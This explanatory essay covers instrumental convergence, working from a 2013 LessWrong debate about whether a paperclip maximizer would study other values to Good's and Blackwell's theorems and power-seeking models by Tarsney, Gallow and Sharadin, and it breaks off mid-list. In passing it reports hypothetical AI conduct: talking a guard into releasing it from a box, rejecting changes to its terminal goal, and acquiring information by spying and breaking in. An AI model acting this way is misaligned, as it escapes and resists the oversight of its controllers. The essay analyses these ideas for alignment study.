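# Is knowledge useful whatever an agent wants, and must it set its own values aside to gain it?

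## The question and the exchange that posed it

The field of AI alignment studies how to make artificial agents pursue the goals people intend for them. Writers in the field often reason about the paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Would such a machine study anthropology? If it did, would it have to stop caring about paperclips, at least for a time, to do the work well?

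The example raises two general questions. The first is whether knowledge is useful to an agent whatever the agent wants, including knowledge of how agents with quite different values work. The second is whether an agent can study values, its own or those of others, while still holding its own. In 2013 a handful of commenters debated both questions in a long thread on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. They wrote informally and settled little, but the thread contains most of the arguments that philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers make at greater length.

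### Goals, expected utility and the paperclip maximizer

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a terminal goal. For the paperclip maximizer, paperclips are terminal, and steel, electricity and factories are instrumental. If the machine found a way to make paperclips without steel, it would have no further use for steel. Convergent instrumental goals are those that would help agents with a wide range of terminal goals, as money helps people who want to spend it on very different things. In this debate, "values" generally means terminal goals.

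LessWrong's reference entry *paperclip maximizer* defines the machine as an agent that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. The entry also gives it a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent wants it. The number is the count of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, so a paperclip that lasts two years counts as much as two that last a year each.

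When an agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose an old press is certain to make 1,000 paperclips, while a new one has a 60 per cent chance of making 2,000 and otherwise jams and makes none. The new press has an expected yield of 0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 1,200 paperclips, so the maximizer chooses it, provided that all the paperclips last equally long.

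LessWrong allows for a bounded version of the machine, which can't calculate perfectly. It has to prefer the action with more expected paperclips only among the actions whose consequences it has worked out.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal, because skill at finding means to an end does not determine the end. A machine could therefore be intelligent enough to threaten people without seeing paperclips as a foolish thing to live for. In an essay on the paperclip story, the computer scientist Venkat Arun concludes only that "intelligence does not guarantee that an agent shares our values". The thesis is stronger, since it covers nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal. But it is about which agents are possible, so it leaves open whether an agent that starts with a strange goal will keep it.

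According to LessWrong's reference entry, a paperclip maximizer able to rewrite its own program would do whatever science its goal required, but would not give itself a different utility function, because it would expect fewer paperclips to exist as a result. This was the accepted view on the forum, and the 2013 thread is largely one commenter's attempt to show that doing the science would eventually lead the machine to abandon its goal.

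### The exchange

The commenter, Bugmaster, began with a parable well known on the forum about the Pebblesorters, imagined creatures that care above all about sorting pebbles into heaps. Their values struck him as silly and arbitrary, and he thought he could see this because he viewed them from outside. He argued that neither Pebblesorters nor humans can view their own values this way, because they can't read their own source code. An AI could run a copy of itself in a virtual machine, step through the copy with a debugger (a tool that halts a program at each instruction so a programmer can inspect it), see its concern for pebbles as a stranger would, and rewrite itself to care about something else.

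The first people to reply asked by what standard the machine would judge a goal "silly". Bugmaster had no firm answer, but he proposed an experiment in which the machine could make many copies of itself, give each a different goal, and watch which further goals they all came to have. Goals that every copy came to have might hint at an objectively best set of goals. If there was no such set, the machine might settle on whichever goal was easiest to achieve. One commenter replied that a paperclip maximizer and an ice cream maximizer will both try to bring matter under their control, which shows only that different terminal goals share means. The same commenter asked why a paperclip maximizer would want to run experiments on morality, and what result could make it better at producing paperclips.

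Bugmaster answered with an argument from general knowledge, meaning knowledge sought without a particular use in view. He asked why people study the properties of crystals instead of working on a cure for cancer, if every experiment must show its use beforehand. He argued that general knowledge is worth some resources because an agent that knows more about the universe can control it better, "regardless of what you want to control it for". The law of gravity is not about paperclips, but a machine that never discovered it would struggle to fill space with them. A machine that put all its resources into better paperclip techniques would be unlikely to discover electromagnetism or atomic theory, so its factories would still run on steam.

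One objection was that people are a poor model for this, because humans do a great deal of research out of enjoyment, and science would look very different if all of it served a single goal. The commenter who made a second objection agreed that the machine would do research but denied that research could lead where Bugmaster wanted. The commenter suggested putting the words "In order to maximize expected paperclips, I" in front of each thing the machine might do. "Perform physics experiments" completes the sentence sensibly, as does talking a human guard into letting the machine out of its box, but "Modify my values to fit objective morality" does not. Even if an objective morality existed and the machine found it, the discovery would be useful mainly for predicting the behaviour of agents who follow it.

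Bugmaster wrongly suspected that his critics were assuming the machine could read part of its program but not alter it. One of them replied that the machine is able to change its terminal goal, but when it considers wanting staples instead of paperclips, it predicts that the change would lead to fewer paperclips and rejects it.

So far the dispute had been about what the machine would choose to do. Bugmaster now combined two of his premises. Almost any goal calls for some curiosity, and a curious agent with full access to its own program will sooner or later turn its curiosity on itself, after which, he wrote, "all bets are off". His main critic, with whom he argued for most of the rest of the thread, returned to the Pebblesorters. The critic argued that people find Pebblesorters silly because they judge them by human values, and that without any values nothing would seem sillier than anything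 else. A person could try to see human morality as the Babyeaters do (aliens who eat their own young, from a story also popular on the forum), but would want to keep a human veto over the result. Clippy, the forum's name for the paperclip maximizer, would be in the same position.

Bugmaster thought this was a good point but was not sure he agreed. Surely, he said, some goals are sillier than others even from a neutral standpoint, such as flying to Mars in a hot air balloon. The critic conceded that a neutral observer could call a behaviour irrational given what the agent wants, but said it could not rank the wants themselves. Bugmaster asked what would stop an agent that adopted this standpoint from picking a new goal at random, if every goal looked equally arbitrary from there. Saying that the agent would pick the goal that yields the most paperclips does not answer this, because at that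 moment the agent does not care about paperclips.

The critic asked why Clippy would adopt such a standpoint and then let it change Clippy's goals. An agent can alter itself without doing this. A person who wanted to go without sleep could have a machine make the necessary changes to their brain, and the machine wouldn't need to judge anything. Learning that one's values are arbitrary also doesn't oblige one to drop them. Most people on the forum already believed their own values were arbitrary and had kept them.

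Bugmaster replied that Clippy would take up the outside standpoint for the same reason that anthropologists study societies unlike their own and biologists study dogs, which is to acquire general knowledge. Such knowledge, he argued, helps with any terminal goal, or at least any that involves the rest of the universe in some way. He thought that humans hold on to values they know to be arbitrary because they cannot replace them or truly imagine being without them, and that Clippy would have neither limitation.

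The critic used the comparison with anthropologists to raise an objection. Anthropologists keep their human values when they go into the field and still come back with knowledge, so the critic asked, "Why would Clippy need to suspend its values to acquire knowledge?"

Here Bugmaster narrowed his claim. He had meant only that an agent's values prevent it, or at least hinder it, from learning about those values. He agreed that it would be far too strong to say an agent must suspend its values to learn anything at all. A Pebblesorter that examines its own concern for pebbles will be guided by that same concern, and will conclude that the concern makes excellent sense. He said something similar, though more tentatively, about understanding others. When he tried to imagine being Clippy, he found himself imagining someone who felt about paperclips the way he felt about the things he cared about,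 and he doubted that being Clippy would be like this.

The critic thought Clippy a bad example of the difficulty because Clippy knows what each part of its code does. It can point to the lines that make it value paperclips, understand that changing them would change its values, and decline to change them. Bugmaster thought this understanding was shallow, like knowing that a mountain grows by three centimetres a year without knowing any plate tectonics. A deeper understanding would tell the agent how it came to have these values, even if there had been no good reason. The critic replied that humans can already explain their own values in this way, using game theory and the circumstances in which the species evolved. Bugmaster was not convinced that people even know what their fundamental values are.

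They argued next about the danger. Bugmaster had said that if he could build a copy of himself with altered core values and step through it in a debugger, he probably would. The critic answered that Gandhi would not want to leave his morality in the hands of a murderous version of himself. Bugmaster asked where that caution stops, and whether he should also avoid psychology in case learning about his preferences led him to change them. The critic set the limit at the point where an agent suspects that its actions could realistically alter its fundamental values. But an agent may not see that point coming. Bugmaster said that some people start studying the Bible with no thought of losing their faith and finish as atheists. He called religious faith a non-fundamental value, so by his own description the case is an analogy. The critic had meanwhile suggested ways to limit the risk, such as sealing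 copies off from Clippy's own software.

Bugmaster's last argument was more gradual. Suppose that a programmer has left a useless test among Clippy's goals, one that rejects any action which both has and lacks some property. No action could fail the test, so it only uses computing time. The critic agreed that Clippy would probably delete it if the deletion meant more paperclips, and also found it plausible that Clippy would drop a goal that was always met whenever another one was. Bugmaster concluded that Clippy is willing to edit its goals so long as the outcome stays the same. To check its edits, he said, it will have to run altered copies of itself and watch them, and from there it is a small step to running copies with different fundamental motives. The critic disagreed, because deleting redundant code saves resources, whereas running copies with other motives uses a great deal of computation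 on something unlikely to yield paperclips. Even a Clippy that ran such copies, the critic added, would probably not change its own terminal goal. The two also disagreed about how an agent can tell in advance which research will be useful, using examples that ranged from radio waves to an imaginary collider for proteins.

Neither persuaded the other. Bugmaster still thought that Clippy would study everything, including itself, and that its terminal goals would then become unstable. He accepted that the earlier Clippy would not have wanted this, but thought it would happen anyway.

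### Four claims in one argument

Bugmaster presented all this as a single line of thought, and his critics mostly answered it as one. It contains four claims, and each needs its own defence:

1. General research pays for an agent with nearly any terminal goal.
2. The research that pays includes research on agents with other values.
3. To do that research well, an agent must suspend its own values.
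4. Doing it makes the agent's own values unstable.

A reader can accept that research is useful, including research on other agents, and still reject both suspension and instability. The main critic held a similar view. He disputed how much Clippy should devote to such research, and he denied throughout that it had to stop valuing paperclips to learn.

Other combinations are possible. Someone might grant that physics is useful for any goal but doubt that anthropology is, since an agent with no neighbours has nobody to predict. Someone might think that good research on alien values (terminal goals very unlike the researcher's own) requires suspension, but that the researcher takes up the old values again afterwards with no harm done. One can also accept instability and reject suspension. Bugmaster's Bible reader studied without setting faith aside, and the study gradually destroyed it.

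The thread uses the idea of an outside view for at least three activities, only one of which is suspending values. An agent models another's values when it represents what the other wants well enough to predict it, without being moved by it. It suspends its own values when it temporarily stops judging and choosing by its own terminal goals. It adopts the other's values when they begin to guide its own choices. A Clippy that steps through an altered copy in a debugger is modelling. A Clippy that looks at all goals through the neutral lens, and does not care about paperclips while it does so, has suspended its values. If it wants staples afterwards, it has adopted new ones. Bugmaster's argument starts with modelling and ends with adoption, and much of the disagreement is about whether the steps in between follow.

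None of the four claims depends on an objective morality. Bugmaster thought it very unlikely that one exists, and could picture it only as a kind of natural law that, like gravity, would harm an agent that ignored it. His worry about stability is strongest if there is no objective morality, because Clippy would then learn from its research that wanting paperclips is arbitrary.

If studying other values tends to unsettle an agent's own, a paperclip maximizer has to count that against the study, because a future self that has lost interest in paperclips will make few of them. Any argument for this instability therefore weakens the claim that such knowledge is useful whatever an agent wants, at least for an agent that can foresee the risk. Bugmaster replied, in effect, that an agent cannot foresee it, because even one that knew its terminal goals exactly might have no way to predict which inquiries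 would lead it to change them.

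## The case that knowledge serves any terminal goal

Alignment theorists had argued in print that knowledge is useful to agents with almost any goal several years before Bugmaster took up the idea on LessWrong. Decades earlier, statisticians and philosophers had proved a narrower claim. If an agent learns something without giving anything up, and then does what it thinks best, it can't expect to do worse than if it had stayed ignorant. The proof works for any terminal goal, but real agents may not meet its assumptions.

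### Information as an instrumental goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He began with self-knowledge, arguing that a system that seeks goals will try to model its own operation and improve itself.

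Omohundro gave the reasoning in a talk on the paper, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Any system that pursues a goal can, once it is powerful enough, change its own software and hardware. A change that makes it learn faster will benefit it for the rest of its existence, but one that subtly alters its goal will, by its present standards, spoil everything it does afterwards. It therefore has reason to study itself in detail and work out exactly what its goals are before it changes anything. Bugmaster expected such study to weaken the agent's commitment to its goal, whereas Omohundro's system studies itself partly to protect that goal from accidental changes.

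In a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro extended the argument to knowledge of the outside world. His example is a robot that wants only to win chess games against good players. It would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, and from better search algorithms. More generally, he expected such systems to acquire information by trading, spying, breaking in and building better sensors. They would also try to detect deception and resist manipulation, which is hard to do without some understanding of the agents who might deceive them.

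The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general principle, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that many intelligent agents are likely to share some instrumental goals, and he counted information among them because better-informed agents tend to make better decisions. But he wrote only that agents will "tend to" value "many kinds" of information, and he named exceptions, such as an agent that can rely on expert advice.

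An agent doesn't have to be curious to seek knowledge. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers alignment, compares this to buying airline tickets. Nearly all airline passengers have bought tickets, but they did so to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. In the same way, a paperclip maximizer would work out how many more paperclips it could make if it knew a given fact, and would look for the facts that would help most. Natural selection gave humans curiosity as a separate motive, but on this account a machine that didn't enjoy research would still do it, though it might choose different subjects.

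### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it can learn something before it chooses. It equals the expected utility of the agent's best decisions with the information minus the expected utility of its best decision without it.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer has to choose between digging for iron ore under a nearby hill and melting down scrap. It gives a probability of 0.3 that the ore is there. Digging yields 10 tonnes of paperclips if there is ore and nothing if there isn't, while melting scrap yields 4 tonnes either way. The expected yield from digging is 0.3 × 10 = 3 tonnes, so the machine melts scrap and gets 4.

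Now suppose that it can first run a free test that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not there is ore. The probability of a positive result is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Bayes' rule gives the probability of ore after a positive result: divide the probability that there is ore and the test is positive, 0.24, by the probability that the test is positive at all, 0.38. The answer is about 0.63, so digging now has an expected yield of 6.3 tonnes and beats scrap. After a negative result the probability of ore falls to 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10, and the machine stays with scrap. Its expected yield with the test is therefore

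0.24 × 10 + 0.14 × 0 + 0.62 × 4 = 4.88 tonnes.

The test is worth 0.88 tonnes on average, so the machine would give up anything less than that to have it. In 24 per cent of cases, the test leads the machine to dig up ore it would otherwise have left in the ground, a gain of 6 tonnes. In 14 per cent of cases, a false positive leads it to dig in an empty hill, and it loses the 4 tonnes it would have made from scrap. The expected gain is (0.24 × 6) − (0.14 × 4) = 1.44 − 0.56 = 0.88 tonnes.

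### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the value of free information is never negative. In his note *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, he was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses the same proof in *The requirement of total evidence* to justify the rule that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

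Good worked within the decision theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954, and Savage had already treated free observations in much the same way. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result before his death in 1930, in a note first published sixty years later. Ramsey (1990) concluded that an agent must expect to gain from finding out whether something is true, unless it is irrelevant.

To state the theorem, let *s* stand for a possible state of the world, *p(s)* for the probability the agent gives it, *a* for an option, and *u(a, s)* for the utility of taking that option in that state. Without information, the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility and expects

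V = max over *a* of Σₛ *p(s)* *u(a, s)*.

With information, it first sees a result *e*, updates its probabilities to *p(s | e)*, and then takes whichever option is best. Before it sees the result, it expects

V* = Σₑ *p(e)* [max over *a* of Σₛ *p(s | e)* *u(a, s)*].

Good's theorem is that V* is at least as large as V.

For the proof, let *b* be the option that is best without information. After any result, *b* is still available, so the best option at that point is at least as good as *b*. This holds for every result, so it also holds for the average over all results:

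V* ≥ Σₑ *p(e)* Σₛ *p(s | e)* *u(b, s)*.

The right-hand side is the expected utility of taking *b* whatever the result. If an agent updates by Bayes' rule, its revised probabilities average out to its original ones, so Σₑ *p(e)* *p(s | e)* = *p(s)*. The right-hand side therefore equals Σₛ *p(s)* *u(b, s)*, which is V. In plain terms, an informed agent can ignore what it has learned and do what it would have done anyway, so it does something else only when it expects to do better.

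Nothing in the proof depends on what the utility function is. It could count paperclips, staples or happy people.

The agent gains from a test only if at least one possible result would change its choice. In the ore example, the machine will dig only if the probability of ore is above 0.4. A test that is right only 60 per cent of the time would raise the probability to no more than 0.39. The machine would melt scrap whatever the result, so the test would be useless to it even though it provides evidence about the ore.

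The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The information is free. The agent spends no time, energy or computation on it that it could have used for something else.
- The agent knows which results are possible and how probable each one is in each state. When it sees a result, it updates by Bayes' rule.
- The agent maximizes expected utility before and after it learns, with the same utility function throughout.
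- The agent has the same options with the information as without it, and an option has the same payoff in a given state whether or not the agent is informed. This excludes cases in which other agents treat it differently because they know what it has learned.
- The agent does not care about knowing or not knowing for its own sake.

The expected gain is also calculated from the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the ore test is no better than a coin toss, but the machine believes it is right 80 per cent of the time. It will then dig in half of all cases and find ore in three out of ten of those, for an average yield of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5 tonnes. It would have done better to refuse the test and take its 4 tonnes, but given its beliefs, it has no way to tell.

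Omohundro argued that advanced systems would come to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximize expected utility, as two of these assumptions require, because otherwise they would waste resources. He described a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could therefore go round in circles forever, wasting time and energy. Competitors would exploit such weaknesses, and a machine able to redesign itself would remove them. Bostrom doubted that the pressure is so general, since an agent with some inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

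The assumption that matters most for Bugmaster's argument is that the agent's utility function stays constant. If a test result could change what the agent wants, it would later judge the best option by different standards, and the step in the proof that compares every later choice with *b* would fail. Good's theorem therefore can't justify research that an agent expects will change what it wants.

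### Agents with opposite goals

Good's theorem guarantees that no agent expects to lose from free information, but it doesn't show that agents with very different goals gain anything from it. The ore example can show how their gains compare.

Imagine a saboteur who wants as few paperclips as possible but has to choose between the same two plans. Every payoff changes sign. Digging now pays −10 if there is ore and 0 if there isn't, while scrap pays −4 either way. Without a test, the saboteur digs, in the hope that the hill is empty, and expects −3. With the test, the saboteur melts scrap after a positive result and digs after a negative one, exactly the reverse of what the maximizer does. The expected payoff is

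0.38 × (−4) + 0.06 × (−10) + 0.56 × 0 = −2.12.

The saboteur gains 0.88, the same amount as the maximizer. Each chooses alone, without competing against the other, and each would be willing to give up the same amount for the test.

The gains are always equal when two agents have the same probabilities, exactly opposite utilities and only two options. The larger of any two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. With expected yields of 3 and 4, for example, the average is 3.5 and half the gap is 0.5, which gives 4. Information doesn't change what the agent expects the average to be, because taking either option regardless of the result is worth as much after the test as before it. The whole gain must therefore come from the gap. If *d* is the amount by which plan A beats plan B before the test, and *d(e)* is the amount after result *e*, then

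value of the test = ½ [Σₑ *p(e)* |*d(e)*| − |*d*|].

Before the test, the gap between digging and scrap is 1 tonne. After a positive result digging is ahead by about 2.32 tonnes, and after a negative one it is behind by about 3.03, so the average gap is 0.38 × 2.32 + 0.62 × 3.03 = 2.76. The value of the test is half the increase in the gap, (2.76 − 1)/2 = 0.88 tonnes. Reversing every payoff turns each *d* into −*d*, but the value stays the same because the formula uses only the size of the gaps.

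A third agent cares only about leaving the hill undisturbed. Melting scrap is worth 4 to it and digging is worth 0, whether or not there is ore. It melts scrap after either result, so the test is worth nothing to it. In the formula, the gap is 4 before the test and 4 after every result. This agent is no less rational than the other two, but nothing it wants depends on the ore.

The equality also fails once there are more than two options. Suppose there is a plan C, buying finished paperclips, which yields 7 tonnes for certain. The maximizer takes it whatever the test shows, because even a positive result makes digging worth only 6.3 tonnes, so the test is now worth nothing to the maximizer. The saboteur would never choose plan C, so for the saboteur the test is still worth 0.88. Good's theorem still holds for both agents, because neither expects to lose anything by running the test.

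### Blackwell's theorem

Good compared having a piece of information with having none. In papers from 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell compared two sources of information and asked when one is at least as useful as the other for everyone.

Blackwell called such a source an experiment, meaning any procedure whose result depends at least partly on the state of the world. Garbling an experiment means altering its result by a random procedure that doesn't itself depend on the state. Suppose a clerk copies out the results of the 80 per cent ore test but, at random, writes down the opposite one time in six. The clerk's reports will be right with probability 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.7. A test that is right 70 per cent of the time is therefore a garbled version of the 80 per cent test.

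Blackwell's theorem is that one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever their options, payoffs and starting probabilities, exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first.

Half of this is easy to see, because an agent with the 80 per cent test can imitate the clerk by rolling a die and so achieve whatever an agent with the 70 per cent test can. The 70 per cent test is worth 0.42 to both the maximizer and the saboteur, less than half the value of the better test. The other half is harder to prove. If an experiment is not a garbled version of its rival, some decision-maker would do better with it than with the rival.

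This defines exactly when one state of knowledge is better than another whatever the goal. Complete knowledge of the state of the world ranks highest, since anyone who has it can reproduce the results of any other experiment by adding noise. Complete ignorance ranks lowest, because a coin toss is a garbled version of any experiment. Good's theorem follows as a special case.

In many pairs of experiments between these extremes, neither is a garbled version of the other. Suppose a sensitive test for ore is always positive when there is ore, but also positive half the time when there is none. A strict test is never positive without ore, but misses half the ore there is. To the paperclip maximizer, which melts scrap by default, the sensitive test is worth 0.4 tonnes and the strict test 0.9. If scrap yielded only 1 tonne, the machine would dig by default and would mainly want to know when the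 hill was certainly empty. The sensitive test would then be worth 0.35 tonnes and the strict test nothing. So two agents that both want paperclips can disagree about which test is better if their scrap yields different amounts.

The same is true of whole subjects. Blackwell's theorem does not rank a course in physics against a course in anthropology, because neither is a garbled version of the other. But knowing both is at least as good for any agent as knowing only one, because the agent can always ignore the other. The theorem therefore supports adding anthropology to physics when learning them uses no resources, but it does not determine which to choose when an agent can learn only one.

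Blackwell's result also helps explain why an agent might want general knowledge. An agent often can't tell which decisions it will face later, but free knowledge won't make any of them go worse in expectation, and it may make some go better. Suppose the maximizer has a one in ten chance of ever having to choose between the hill and the scrap, and the test would be useless otherwise. The test is then worth 0.088 tonnes to it today. The more decisions a piece of knowledge might bear on, the more such amounts the agent can add up, and Bugmaster's example, the law of gravity, bears on a great many.

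In both theorems, the unknown state can be another agent's values as well as a physical fact. Suppose strangers have settled nearby, and that with probability 0.3 they are Pebblesorters, who would trade steel for a load of pebbles. Carting pebbles to them yields 10 tonnes of paperclips if they are Pebblesorters and nothing if they aren't, while staying at home yields 4. Watching what the strangers collect identifies their values correctly 80 per cent of the time. The calculation is the same as before, so studying the strangers' values is worth 0.88 tonnes to a machine that has no interest in pebbles. The machine models those values without adopting them, and still measures every payoff in paperclips. As in Good's theorem, the result holds only if studying the strangers does not change their behaviour.

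### From information to power

In Good's theorem, the agent has a fixed list of options, and information helps it choose among them. Scientific knowledge often helps by adding new options, as electromagnetism would for Bugmaster's steam-driven factories.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled an agent whose available actions depend on its resources. They count technology as a resource, because a technique allows an agent to turn some materials into others. In their model, extra resources can only add to the agent's options, so they can never harm it. The agent will take an action that increases its resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. The reasoning is close to Good's, since an agent can always decline a new option.

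The philosopher Christian Tarsney treats both kinds of benefit in a single framework. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he tries to make precise the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes (at least three). Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

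Tarsney imagines a "random agent" to express ignorance about what an agent wants. It maximizes expected utility, but chance determines its utility function, subject to three conditions. No outcome is more likely than another to get a given utility. No utility function is ruled out. The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, since such an agent would have no goals. When two options are equally good, the agent picks between them at random. Tarsney also assumes that the agent is certain its utilities will not change, as Good's theorem requires.

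He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1.

According to Tarsney's Proposition 1, if one position offers every lottery that another offers, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other. If it also offers some lottery that the other lacks, the agent is strictly more likely to choose it, though not certain to. The agent can't do worse with the larger set, because it includes everything in the smaller one. And for any added lottery that the agent could not already get, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set, as do all the utility functions close to that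 one. A random agent therefore has some chance of preferring an added lottery, in which case it chooses the larger set. Otherwise it is indifferent and tosses a coin.

Under the stronger condition in Proposition 2, the smaller set lies inside the larger one without touching its edge. The agent can then adjust the probabilities of any lottery in the smaller set slightly in any direction and stay within the larger set. If it prefers some outcomes to others, it can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it strictly prefers the larger set. A random agent therefore chooses the larger set with probability 1.

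An agent that declines free information picks one of its actions immediately. An agent that accepts it sees some result first and then picks from the same actions. If it decides to take a certain action whatever the result, it faces the same lottery as if it had never looked. Free information therefore never removes a lottery from the agent's set, so by Proposition 1 a random agent is at least as likely to accept it as to refuse it. Tarsney notes that this is close to Good's theorem. For information in general, he claims only that the set does not shrink, and whether it grows depends on the case.

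The ore test does widen the range of odds the machine can choose from. The possible outcomes are a successful dig, a failed dig and a batch of scrap. Without the test, the machine can dig, melt scrap or choose between them at random, but the chances of a successful and a failed dig are always in the ratio 3 to 7. If it runs the test and digs only after a positive result, it has a 24 per cent chance of success, a 14 per cent chance of failure and a 62 per cent chance of scrap. No strategy could give these odds without the test. An agent picked at random is therefore more likely than not to run the test, but it may be like the one that wants to protect the hill, which has no use for the test.

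Proposition 2 covers cases in which the same knowledge helps everyone. For example, a machine might have three unmarked buttons, each of which produces a different outcome. An agent that doesn't know which button is which has a one-in-three chance of each outcome, whichever it presses. If it reads the wiring diagram, it can produce whichever of the three outcomes it likes with certainty. Every agent that prefers one of the outcomes to another will want to read the diagram if it can do so without giving up anything it values, and this includes agents that want opposite things. General knowledge of how the world works is most like the wiring diagram when an agent can use it to produce many different outcomes.

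Tarsney observes that when Proposition 2 applies, every agent with preferences will accept a risk of a bad outcome to reach the better position, if the risk is small enough. When Proposition 1 alone applies, only some agents will accept such a risk.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that the claim that power is useful is trivial under some definitions of power. Tarsney replies that his propositions are elementary but informative. He is more concerned that the relations are too demanding. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so an agent will rarely face two positions where one includes all the possibilities of the other.

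He also proves that no notion of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are three outcomes. With a veto, an agent can rule out one of them and face even odds between the other two. With a boost, it can raise the probability of one to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for two outcomes and 0 for the third, expects a utility of 1 from the veto and 4/5 from the boost, so it prefers the veto. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others, expects 1/2 from the veto and 3/5 from the boost, so it prefers the boost. Which one a random agent will prefer depends on how common each kind of agent is, and someone who knows nothing about agents' goals can't know that.

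This is the same kind of gap as in Blackwell's theorem. Knowing how to avoid one disaster and knowing how to bring about one triumph can both be useful to many agents, but neither is more useful than the other for every goal. Tarsney also grants that information is almost never free, and he does not argue that the goals of actual AI systems will resemble random ones.

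## The case that its usefulness depends on the goal, the cost and the situation

The ore test is worth 0.88 tonnes of paperclips to the maximizer. If running it uses up 1 tonne of steel, the maximizer expects 3.88 tonnes of paperclips with the test and 4 without, so it skips the test and melts its scrap. Cases like this are common, and several philosophers have concluded that "knowledge is useful for any goal" is too strong if it means that every agent should learn more. The weaker reading, that knowledge does no harm when getting it uses no resources, doesn't predict what an agent will do.

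### Reasons not to learn

Bostrom made much of the case against pursuing information without limit. He argued that an agent may have little reason to learn more if it has expert advisers, or if the facts will never affect its decisions. Learning also takes time and effort, and so does storing and processing the results.

His example is the sea squirt. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, because an animal that never moves again has little need for complex information processing. Its needs remain much the same, but its situation has changed because it no longer has to choose a rock.

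How much an agent loses by learning also depends on what it wants. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If she stopped to improve her mind first, the milk would arrive later. The loss also depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose the ore test is free but takes a year, and two machines want only paperclips and have the same beliefs about the hill. One values next year's paperclips as highly as today's, while the other values them at 80 per cent. The patient machine waits for its 4.88 tonnes. The impatient one values them at only 0.8 × 4.88 = 3.90 tonnes, so it melts scrap today.

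Some people reply that learning would cost a superintelligence too little to matter. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right about delay and about other uses the agent might have for its resources. But the energy needed to work something out is a physical quantity, and a cleverer machine may well need less of it.

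Some goals include not knowing something. A reader who wants the end of a detective novel to surprise her can't get what she wants by looking it up. Good's theorem doesn't apply to her, because it assumes that agents don't care about knowledge for its own sake, and Bostrom lists goals like hers as a separate exception. He also mentions strategic reasons for ignorance, but these arise only when other agents are involved.

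He thinks the case for cognitive enhancement is strongest when an agent's goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence, with a decisive advantage over everyone else. Such an agent would value a better mind very highly, but this claim doesn't cover agents with other kinds of goals or in other situations.

### How much knowledge, compared with what

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin proposes that an act promotes a goal relative to a specific alternative act if it makes the goal more likely than that alternative would. Suppose a job applicant will get the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean. Writing to the head promotes the goal compared with writing to the college president, who would turn the applicant down, but not compared with writing to the dean. The alternative needs to be specified because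 an act can guarantee success without making it any more likely than it would otherwise have been. Writing to the head does this if the applicant would otherwise write to the dean.

Sharadin uses this to criticise Bostrom's argument about resources. Acquiring an extreme amount of resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but often no better than acquiring a moderate amount. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. The same goes for knowledge. The buyer needs to know where the shop is, but not a complete theory of retailing.

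Extra knowledge may promote even modest goals. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could still check its count repeatedly, and each check would make success slightly more certain. Similarly, a buyer who knew everything about the shop would know if it had closed early. On Sharadin's account, any increase in the probability of success counts as promoting the goal.

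The increases soon become tiny, though. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent has miscounted, and each check cuts the remaining chance by 90 per cent. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points to the probability of success, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it will go on checking forever. If each check has a downside as bad as losing 0.05 points, the agent will stop after two. Sharadin suspects that reasons of this kind are usually extremely weak, in which case we can't use them to predict much about an agent that has anything else to do.

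### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what anyone could predict about Sia without knowing what she wants. He represents her desires by giving a number to every complete way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her better. Chance picks the numbers, subject to three conditions:

- Every world has the same expected number.
- A world is as likely to exceed that number by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
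- The number for one world provides no evidence about the number for any other.

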